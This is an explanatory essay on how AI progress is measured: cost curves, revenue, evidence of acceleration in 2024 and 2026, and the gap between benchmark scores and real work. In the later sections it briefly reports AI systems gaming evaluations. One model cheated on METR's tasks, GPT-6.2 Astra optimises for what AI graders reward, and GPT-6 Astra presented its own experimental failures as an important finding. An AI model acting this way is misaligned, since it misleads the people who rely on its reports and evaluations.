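Loss doesn't translate into useful work in any obvious way. Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which has a true zero and correlates weakly with intelligence, although someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as clever. A tiny fall in loss could mean that a model has learned to reason correctly in rare but important cases, or only that it predicts punctuation slightly better.

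### Cost

A score also depends on how much the tester spends. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that a model's capability is a curve over computing power used during the test, and not a single number. METR (2026), in a review of possible metrics by Tom Cunningham, sets out the options for reading such a curve. An invented example, with people and an AI agent trying to speed up a program, shows how they differ:

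| Budget | Agent's speed-up | Person's speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | 1% |
| $1,000 | 14% | 10% |
| $10,000 | 15% | 40% |

The agent is far ahead at a fixed budget of $100 and far behind at $10,000. The two are level at the expenditure horizon, which lies somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000. The agent reaches a score of 10% at a tenth of the cost.

Each measure fails under different conditions. Score at a fixed budget misleads if the agent would keep improving with more money. The expenditure horizon has no finite value once agents beat people at every budget, though the ratio of costs at a fixed score still works. But that ratio can't measure a new ability. No amount of money gets this agent to 40%, so a successor that reached it for $5,000 would cut the cost of that score from infinite to $5,000, while a chart of costs at 10% might not change at all. METR cites evidence that newer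 models improve mainly by doing harder tasks more reliably, and less by doing the same tasks more cheaply.

Costs also affect how to interpret time horizons. Toby Ord warns that if the cost of running the best agents grows faster than their horizons, part of the trend comes from higher spending, and agents become less competitive with people even as their horizons lengthen. But Redwood Research finds that models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what people would cost, and that this share hasn't risen so far as horizons have grown.

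### Revenue

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI's progress. Money has a true zero and equal steps, and the amount customers will pay for an upgrade directly shows its value to them. A doubling of unemployment would matter to everyone, but few people could say why an index score of 300 should.

Revenue still isn't a measure of capability. In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, a slightly better product can earn many times as much, just as the best footballers earn far more than slightly worse ones. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers change their habits, so it can lag behind what models can do. Exponential growth is a problem for revenue too. Another reader of *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* liked revenue as a measure, but noted that if the trend continued, Anthropic would earn as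 much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

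## Has progress sped up since 2024, or has the measure changed?

Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons suggest very different shapes for AI progress, but both trends get steeper in 2024, even though METR's is plotted on a logarithmic axis. They seem to confirm independently that progress sped up, unless the tests behind both charts also changed at about that time. Progress shows signs of speeding up again in 2026, based partly on different evidence and possibly for a different reason.

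### Testing for a bend

A line with a breakpoint always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so it is easy to find a bend after the fact. A commenter raised this objection to METR's chart in the forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*. METR's first hint of a faster trend in 2024 was also based on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves to each of four metrics and judges them by how well they predict later models. The curves range from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured its errors over the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the process. A curve that bends only to follow noise should do badly on this test, because the noise doesn't continue.

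| Metric | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|
| The ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022 | Yes |
| Logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon | Yes |
| An index of several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| An index of results on WeirdML V2 | No, a single straight line predicted best |

Across the three metrics that sped up, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise rate. The choice affects forecasts because the pair of lines implies a single change of pace in 2024, while the curves imply that progress keeps getting faster. The researchers also chose the eight candidates after the speedup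 had appeared, and testing on later data can't fully correct for that.

The link to reasoning models is loose. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer in the same few months, and Epoch AI uses "reasoning" as a label for both. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the index's acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and the acceleration in METR's time horizons to October. A participant in the forum discussion suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024 and was unusually good at software, had already benefited from reinforcement learning without producing long chains of reasoning.

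WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions, which could explain why WeirdML scores show no acceleration. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration. The other three metrics concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

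### Fourteen points a year against six

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 index points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. These rates come from trend lines through 13 record-setting reasoning models and ten non-reasoning ones. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line is at about 132.6, a gap equal to roughly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

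The slower figure depends on where the earlier trend line starts. Epoch AI starts it in March 2023 with GPT-4, which it considers the first true frontier model in the standard dataset. But GPT-4 was itself a large advance. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scores 113, and if the original March 2022 version was about as good, the index rose 13 points in the year up to GPT-4's release, nearly as fast as reasoning models have improved since.

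The pace from that GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, the last model on the old line, would be about 8 points a year instead of 6. Reasoning models would then be improving about 1.7 times as fast, rather than 2.2 times. Part of the contrast would come from a slow stretch just after GPT-4.

### New tests for new models

Lewis offers a rival explanation for the bend. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, but so did many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where these models do best. If the mix of tests shifts towards the skills that are improving fastest, an index can rise faster even if progress in each skill has not sped up.

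Suppose models' knowledge improves by 5 points a year and their reasoning by 15, both before and after 2024. An index that weights knowledge at 80% and reasoning at 20% rises by 7 points a year. If new benchmarks reverse the weights, it rises by 13.

A shift like this should also make the new benchmarks appear to separate models more sharply. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have, on average, about 1.5 times the discrimination (how sharply a benchmark separates models) of older ones. The ratio rose to about two when he turned off a setting that pulls the estimates towards zero.

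The explanation fits Epoch AI's other metrics fairly well. WeirdML is a single benchmark with low discrimination, so a changing mix of benchmarks can't have bent its trend. In the mathematics index, only one of the main benchmarks, MATH Level 5, dates from before 2024, and its discrimination is 30% to 40% lower than the newer ones'. Lewis thinks the bend in that index looks smaller than the ECI's, as he would expect from his explanation, but admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

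The easiest quarter or so of the tasks in METR's suite are mostly short, single software actions, and most of the rest come from a separate set of longer tasks. Models' raw scores begin to climb faster once they pass about 25%, which is where the tasks start to come mostly from the longer set.

Longer tasks should separate models more sharply, because every one of their many steps has to succeed. A small improvement on single steps becomes a much larger one on the whole task, as in Fogelson and colleagues' simple model. A steady rate of improvement would therefore look faster on long tasks than on short ones. In its original paper, METR did find a steeper trend when it used only the set of longer tasks.

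If Lewis is right, the two charts bend together because both moved on to reasoning-heavy tests at about the same time, and their agreement adds little evidence. He doesn't claim to have proved it. Benchmarks might have become better at separating models while Epoch AI's formula correctly allowed for this, in which case the acceleration is real. Most testing has involved models that score around 150, so benchmarks that are far too easy or too hard for them have few informative results and may also get low discrimination estimates for that reason alone. Lewis's choice of 2024 as the dividing line was arbitrary, and he looked up some missing release dates himself.

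Someone could test which account is right by building the index twice, once from the older benchmarks and once from the newer ones. In the invented case, the older index would rise 7 points a year throughout and the newer one 13, and neither would speed up. If there were a real, general acceleration, both would speed up. Lewis considered a test of this kind but didn't run it, because the data are already sparse and splitting them could hide a real acceleration.

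Researchers could use simulation to test how serious that problem is. They could generate artificial scores with a known bend, delete as many as are missing from the real table, and count how often the bend still appears in the split index. For METR's chart, they could fit the trend to the longer tasks alone and check whether it still bends in 2024.

### How release dates can bend a line

Even with perfect tests, a chart of the best model so far can show a false acceleration if companies start releasing models more often. Suppose companies improve their models by one point every month. They release one model in January, which scores 0, then nothing for the rest of the year, and then a new model every month from the following January. The best public score averages 0 in the first year and 17.5 in the second, but the average score of the companies' best models, released or not, rises by only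 12. The extra 5.5 points come from progress that the companies made in the first year but did not release until the second.

Epoch AI guarded against this by preparing the data in four ways:

- only models that set a new record
- only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- a daily score that rises in a straight line from one record to the next

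In the invented example, the last method gives the correct improvement of 12 points. Epoch AI's main conclusions held under all four methods. Epoch AI also removed individual models, or blocks of days, to see whether a different curve would then predict best.

Combining companies' revenue can also produce an acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it.

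These checks make it unlikely that chance and release schedules explain all of the 2024 bend. Scores on checkable mathematics and programming problems very probably started rising faster. It is much less certain that general capability began improving two to three times as fast, because that figure depends on where the old trend starts and on tests that changed along with the models.

### Did progress speed up again in 2026?

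Public models showed little sign of another bend in the trend until late 2026. Epoch AI's straight line for reasoning models predicted a score of 162.0 for June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. No later model in the data had beaten it by 1 September, when the line had reached about 165. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on Globaia's chart of the same index, compared with the line's prediction of about 168. A score of 174 is near the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction range, but one model can't establish a new slope, and refitting the index can move scores by a point or two.

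Time horizons don't settle the matter either. In February, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was double that of the previous leader, released only two months earlier. But the estimate was so imprecise that Lee couldn't tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Better evidence came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The paper reports how well the company's models predict held-out text, in this case OpenAI's own code, after pretraining and before any later training. This record doesn't depend on a changing set of benchmarks. The measure is log-perplexity, the average prediction error per token, so lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4.

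The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. Loss then fell quickly during 2026, and one model reached about 0.76.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The published figures roughly agree, since loss fell by 0.08 over almost four years, or about 0.02 a year, and then by about 0.15 in 2026. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

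Equal steps in loss aren't equal steps in ability, so a sevenfold change in the pace of loss doesn't mean a sevenfold change in the pace of capability. The ratio also depends on which models are included. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, from April 2026. A line through the best model at each date would therefore date part of the 2026 improvement more than a year earlier.

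A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may also have affected the measure. In 2024, OpenAI adopted a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction, the change would hide some of the progress made after GPT-4 and exaggerate the later speed-up. The new tokenizer would not explain the fall since GPT-5.2 if the newer models all use it. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out data.

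Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the same data with the same tokenizer, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's models improved only because they had trained on similar internal code.

In the same record, loss barely moved while reasoning models were raising benchmark scores, and OpenAI says written-out reasoning doesn't lower it. Most of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 therefore came from steps after pretraining, whereas in 2026 the underlying models improved as well. OpenAI attributes the 2026 fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. It also says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

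### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had reported signs of acceleration at Anthropic earlier that month. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

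The central evidence was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period already includes the first reasoning models, so this speed-up is largely in addition to the one in 2024.

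Epoch AI's public scores show why METR needed data on unreleased models. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or 12.9 points a year. The speed-up since then depends on when the calculation stops:

| Last day counted | Best public Anthropic model | Points a year since Sonnet 4.5 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (157.7) | 16.4 | 1.3 times |
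| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 22.4 | 1.7 times |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 16.8 | 1.3 times |

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, acknowledges that public models alone could support the case for a single jump followed by the old pace. METR also had results for three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Including new unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 times, the figure Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. These models make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump, but a fair comparison has to date old and new models the same way, because a model finishes training well before its release.

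METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. But thezvi notes that the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it seems unlikely that they were just finding what they were looking for.

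The loss record and the Anthropic assessment are together good evidence that at least two leading developers sped up in 2026. The cause is less clear. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic, and estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. OpenAI attributes much less of its own gains to automation. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence.

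### What has happened to discoveries?

If models have become much more capable, their effects should also appear outside tests. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for a change since January in public records of discoveries. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) presents their results, which include these:

| Record | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
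| Security flaws in the browser Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics preprints | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Rating of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware | About 50 points gained a year since 2013 | No sign of acceleration |

The rise in reported security flaws is the clearest change. Epoch AI (2026) counts about 1,550 serious ones from notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. But people have also spent much more money looking for flaws. In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10%. Exploitation often comes months after disclosure, so that gap may narrow.

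In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush found that progress had probably sped up, but that famous lists of open problems provided only weak evidence of this. AI had helped to solve three of the listed problems by August. Their assessment is now out of date, because in November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on Hilbert's, Smale's and the Millennium Prize lists.

A steadily improving model may solve no open problems for years and then, once it is good enough, solve many in a few months, so a burst of discoveries doesn't by itself show that capability began improving faster. OpenAI describes something like this, saying that major mathematical results began to appear when it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76.

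METR found no clear acceleration in algorithmic progress in any of the seven records it examined, although AI had set a new speed record for training a small image classifier. This is puzzling because better algorithms are one of the main ways AI could speed up its own development, and laboratories say their models are already finding them. METR thinks companies may be keeping their best improvements secret. If so, the public record would leave out the discoveries that matter most for the pace of AI.

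## Do gains on a tracker carry over to real work?

Most of the tests behind capability trackers give a model all the files and instructions it needs, and a program marks the result. Employees usually have to find the relevant material themselves, work out what a client or manager wants, and satisfy a person. A model could therefore gain many points on an index while becoming only slightly more useful. Researchers have tested this by showing models' work to the people who would use it.

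### Would a maintainer accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model changes the project's code to fix each problem and gets credit if the changed code passes a set of automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer would also review the change before merging it into the main code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how much difference that review makes.

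METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes by five models from 2024 and 2025, mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore counts 68% as a score of 100%, so a model that produces an acceptable change for 34% of the problems scores 50%.

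Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Models scored 24 percentage points lower on average when maintainers judged them than when the automated grader did. Some rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. Claude Opus 4, for example, passed more of the automated tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work because most of the additional changes that passed had poor code quality.

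The maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated scores, but this is weak evidence that the gap is widening. When METR counted only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automated ones.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer's comments, and better prompting might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. The "half" figure is therefore a poor estimate for current models, but the study is good evidence that passing the tests is not the same as satisfying a maintainer.

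### Do developers work faster with AI?

METR had already measured usefulness more directly in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. At the time, leading models could complete 40% to 52% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified without help.

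A capable model can slow a developer down. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand, and instructing an AI and checking its work takes 45 minutes. If the AI succeeds 60% of the time and the developer redoes each failed task by hand, the average time is 45 + 0.4 × 120, or 93 minutes. If maintainers would accept only half of those successes, the average rises to 45 + 0.7 × 120, or 129 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand. Developers can often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again, so real losses should be smaller.

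METR cautioned that the trial covered early-2025 tools and developers who knew their projects unusually well, and that its results might not apply to other developers. In a February 2026 follow-up, METR estimated that AI sped developers up rather than slowing them down. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect.

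METR considered the new figures unreliable because developers had become too reluctant to work without AI. Some wouldn't take part if they had to do half their tasks that way, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the true time saving may have been larger.

Much larger figures come from Anthropic, which published them while preparing to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that code changes per engineer at the company rose about 5.1 times between December 2025 and May 2026. Deals closed per salesperson rose 1.7 times, and hires per recruiter 1.4 times. The number of code changes is itself a proxy, and AI can inflate it by writing more code than a job needs. Closed deals are harder to inflate, though they also depend on demand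 for Anthropic's products. The company also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't and found a sharp rise in the amount of code. But the engineers weren't assigned at random, so keener or more productive people may have adopted the agents first.

### Work that clients pay for

The Remote Labor Index covers work well beyond software, including architecture, video, audio and product design. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare an AI's work on a real freelance project with a paid professional's. The main score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Scale Labs, which developed the index with the center, reports that the projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9.

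The best score was 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that by July 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the July agents could operate graphical programs directly, and a second AI criticised each result so that the first could revise it. Some of the rise since October may therefore come from a better set-up, but the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 within the July round suggests that better models also made a large difference.

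These scores are far below what METR's time horizons might suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. If that carried over to freelance work, the newer Opus 4.8 should have completed about half of a set of projects with a median length of 11.5 hours, but it completed only one in twelve. The shortfall is consistent with METR's finding that horizons are far shorter on tasks where a model has to see and operate a screen.

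Epoch AI's index does better as a guide to the direction of change:

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 16.1% |

(GPT-5's freelance score comes from the first round, which a reader quoted in a reply to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).) The higher-scoring Claude model is 4.8 index points ahead of the other, and its odds of success are about twice as high (about 1 to 5, compared with 1 to 11). If the odds kept doubling every 4.8 points, Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, would match the professional on slightly more than half of the projects. A trend based on two models is fragile, especially since 16.1% amounts to fewer than 40 projects, but a freelance score for Fable 5.2 would test whether index gains carry over.

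The percentage counts every project equally, whatever its price. The median project was worth $200 and the average $632.60, so a few expensive jobs account for much of the total value. If AI succeeds mostly on the cheaper ones, it could match professionals on 16% of all projects while earning much less than 16% of the fees. Even the successes may be rough, since The Decoder thought none of the three Fable 5 results shown would pass as finished work.

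For OpenAI's GDPval, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built tasks from their own work, across 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). An employer can't tell from that gain how often Astra's work would be good enough to use.

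The research firm SemiAnalysis objects that the original GDPval puts every necessary detail in the prompt, even though finding those details is a large part of most jobs. Its own test, GDPx, gives models up to eight hours in a simulated workplace. One finance assignment involves about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model scored 12% overall in November 2026, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

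GDPx may understate what some models can do, because safety filters lowered their scores in biology and cybersecurity. Other work-like tests can be too hard. The makers of APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, used language models to make some tasks harder. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* finds it unclear how much this made those tasks differ from actual work.

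### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's jobs. In a small trial in early 2026, researcher Anson Ho gave AI systems some of his tasks, and they failed all of them. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, an article by Claude Opus 4.5 looked fine on the surface but had so many problems of style and fact that Ho would rather have started again. He gave AI a 5% chance of writing such an article to his standard by the end of 2026.

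By October, Epoch AI had expanded the trial to six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked each result against a list of things they would expect from an employee, and only a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

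Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could suggest promising research but had trouble carrying it out. In one pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

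A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index. They scored about the same on the index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the staff's tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The test had 11 tasks, so three or four could account for the whole 17-point lead, though one alone could not. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

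An AI system can meet most of a task's requirements and still rarely complete the whole task. If the requirements are independent, the chances multiply, as in Fogelson and colleagues' simple model of multi-step tasks, so a system with an 82% chance of meeting each of 20 requirements will meet them all only about 2% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office tasks based on projects lasting several weeks, showed a similar pattern. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model, yet met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

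Epoch AI's finding that every model failed every task left in its test also partly reflects how it chose those tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing mastered tasks makes sense for a test of what is left to automate.

Fable 5.2 also isn't better at every kind of office work. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat it by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, and passed legal assignments at more than twice its rate. OpenAI supplied those comparisons and chose which tests to publicise. But if they are right, an employer can't rely on either the general index or another employer's test to decide which model to buy.

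### Why scores and usefulness separate

Reinforcement learning is easiest on problems that a computer can check, and benchmarks favour the same problems, so a developer can raise its scores without trying to cheat. Consistent with this, Hong and colleagues found that the models they tested did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement or picking up a style from examples. When asked to make a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 included far too much information, while a human designer drew a simple chart.

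GPT-6.2 Astra may be an extreme case. thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that most users' feedback has been negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make the models "nice to work with". Users who post their reactions aren't a representative sample, but their complaints are consistent with Astra's weaker results on Epoch AI's tasks.

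**Contamination** is a more direct problem. If the questions and answers are public, a model may memorise them during training. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of a benchmark and can solve 60% of the rest. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%, but an employer should expect it to solve only 60% of new problems. SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable because its problems come from public projects whose real fixes are also online. In February 2026 OpenAI argued that contamination and badly designed tests had made it a poor measure of leading models (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* rates the benchmark "Flawed". Dashboards such as AGI.CLOCK still count this kind of test towards AGI.

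Bad tests can also make a model seem less capable than it is. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes problems in the original SWE-bench, where some tests rejected correct fixes and some instructions had several reasonable interpretations, only one of which earned credit. OpenAI created the Verified set in 2024 to remove such problems, but some remained. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* attributes them to the source of the tasks, where contributors wrote tests to check one particular change after a long discussion with maintainers, so another good solution can fail.

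Models can also learn to produce what the grader rewards. The most blatant form is cheating, which left METR without a usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. More subtly, thezvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so an AI judge could miss the problem. Human judges, like those for the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's tasks, make this less likely, but they cost more and are slower.

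Spending can also change the ranking. Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' index at its maximum setting, but thezvi notes that the top models tie at 62 when Fable runs one setting lower. On Agents' Last Exam, Astra's winning score cost about 5% as much per task as Fable's. Epoch AI's index uses each model's best score regardless of cost. But most customers will use a cheaper setting, and some would do better with a slightly weaker model they can afford to run many times.

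### Achievements that a saturated test can't record

A tracker can understate a model's ability as well as exaggerate it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. By then the model had helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. A model that was better at mathematics could gain at most two more points on that tier, whether it was slightly better or could prove theorems that people had failed to prove for a century.

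The second possibility has already happened. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with the mathematician Levent Alpoge, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Most trackers leave out physical work, but the same article reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

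Some users had also noticed a large practical improvement. The newsletter Latent Space tried GPT-6 Astra on every real task its writers could think of, using more than 20 billion tokens, and judged it a fully capable AI engineer. This was an enthusiastic early review rather than a controlled test, and METR's 2025 trial showed that users can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Still, such a review can detect an improvement when scores on the standard benchmarks are already too close to the maximum to show it.

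Differences in how long checking takes probably explain much of the contrast between a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a rejected chart. A computer can verify a formal proof, and a security researcher can often confirm a flaw by triggering it. In the invented example of the two-hour task, AI saves time only if it succeeds more than 37.5% of the time, because each attempt takes 45 minutes of a person's attention. If checking took one minute, a success rate of 1% would be enough. The same unreliable model can therefore be very valuable in mathematics and security but of little or no value to an office that has to read every page it produces.

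## What can a tracker show about whether present methods lead to AGI?

Suppose a tracker's scores are accurate and its gains do carry over to real work. It is tempting to extend the line on the chart and conclude that present methods will produce AGI. Those methods consist, roughly, of training large neural networks on ever more data with ever more computing power, then improving them with reinforcement learning. The conclusion depends on four assumptions:

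- The proxy rises with general capability.
- The trend will continue.
- A known level on the proxy amounts to AGI.
- Nothing outside the proxy will hold progress back.

The best evidence that a proxy rises with general capability is success at tasks no developer prepared for. When developers train for the proxy itself, a higher score is no longer good evidence of greater general capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the think tank RAND, cites research in which GPT-4 guessed missing answer options on the MMLU exam 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen some of the questions. The study also reports that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was optimised for conversational style and differed substantially from the model Meta released.

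Whether a trend will continue depends on its causes. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and that performance has improved predictably with it. But they cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. If AI-generated data can't replace that text, one cause of the trend will weaken.

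A rising trend can be decent evidence that AGI is coming but poor evidence that present methods will produce it, because developers can change their methods between one point on the chart and the next, as they did when they introduced reasoning models in 2024. If researchers find a new method whenever an old one stalls, scores will keep rising even though no single method would have been enough.

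No tracker has a tested threshold for AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. For time horizons, Ajeya Cotra of METR suggests a possible threshold of 80 hours in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). An AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some copies handing out work to others, because longer projects are easier to divide. Several people can't easily share a one-hour task such as fixing a failing test, where each step depends on the one before, but they can share a month-long project and can nearly always share one that takes years of work.

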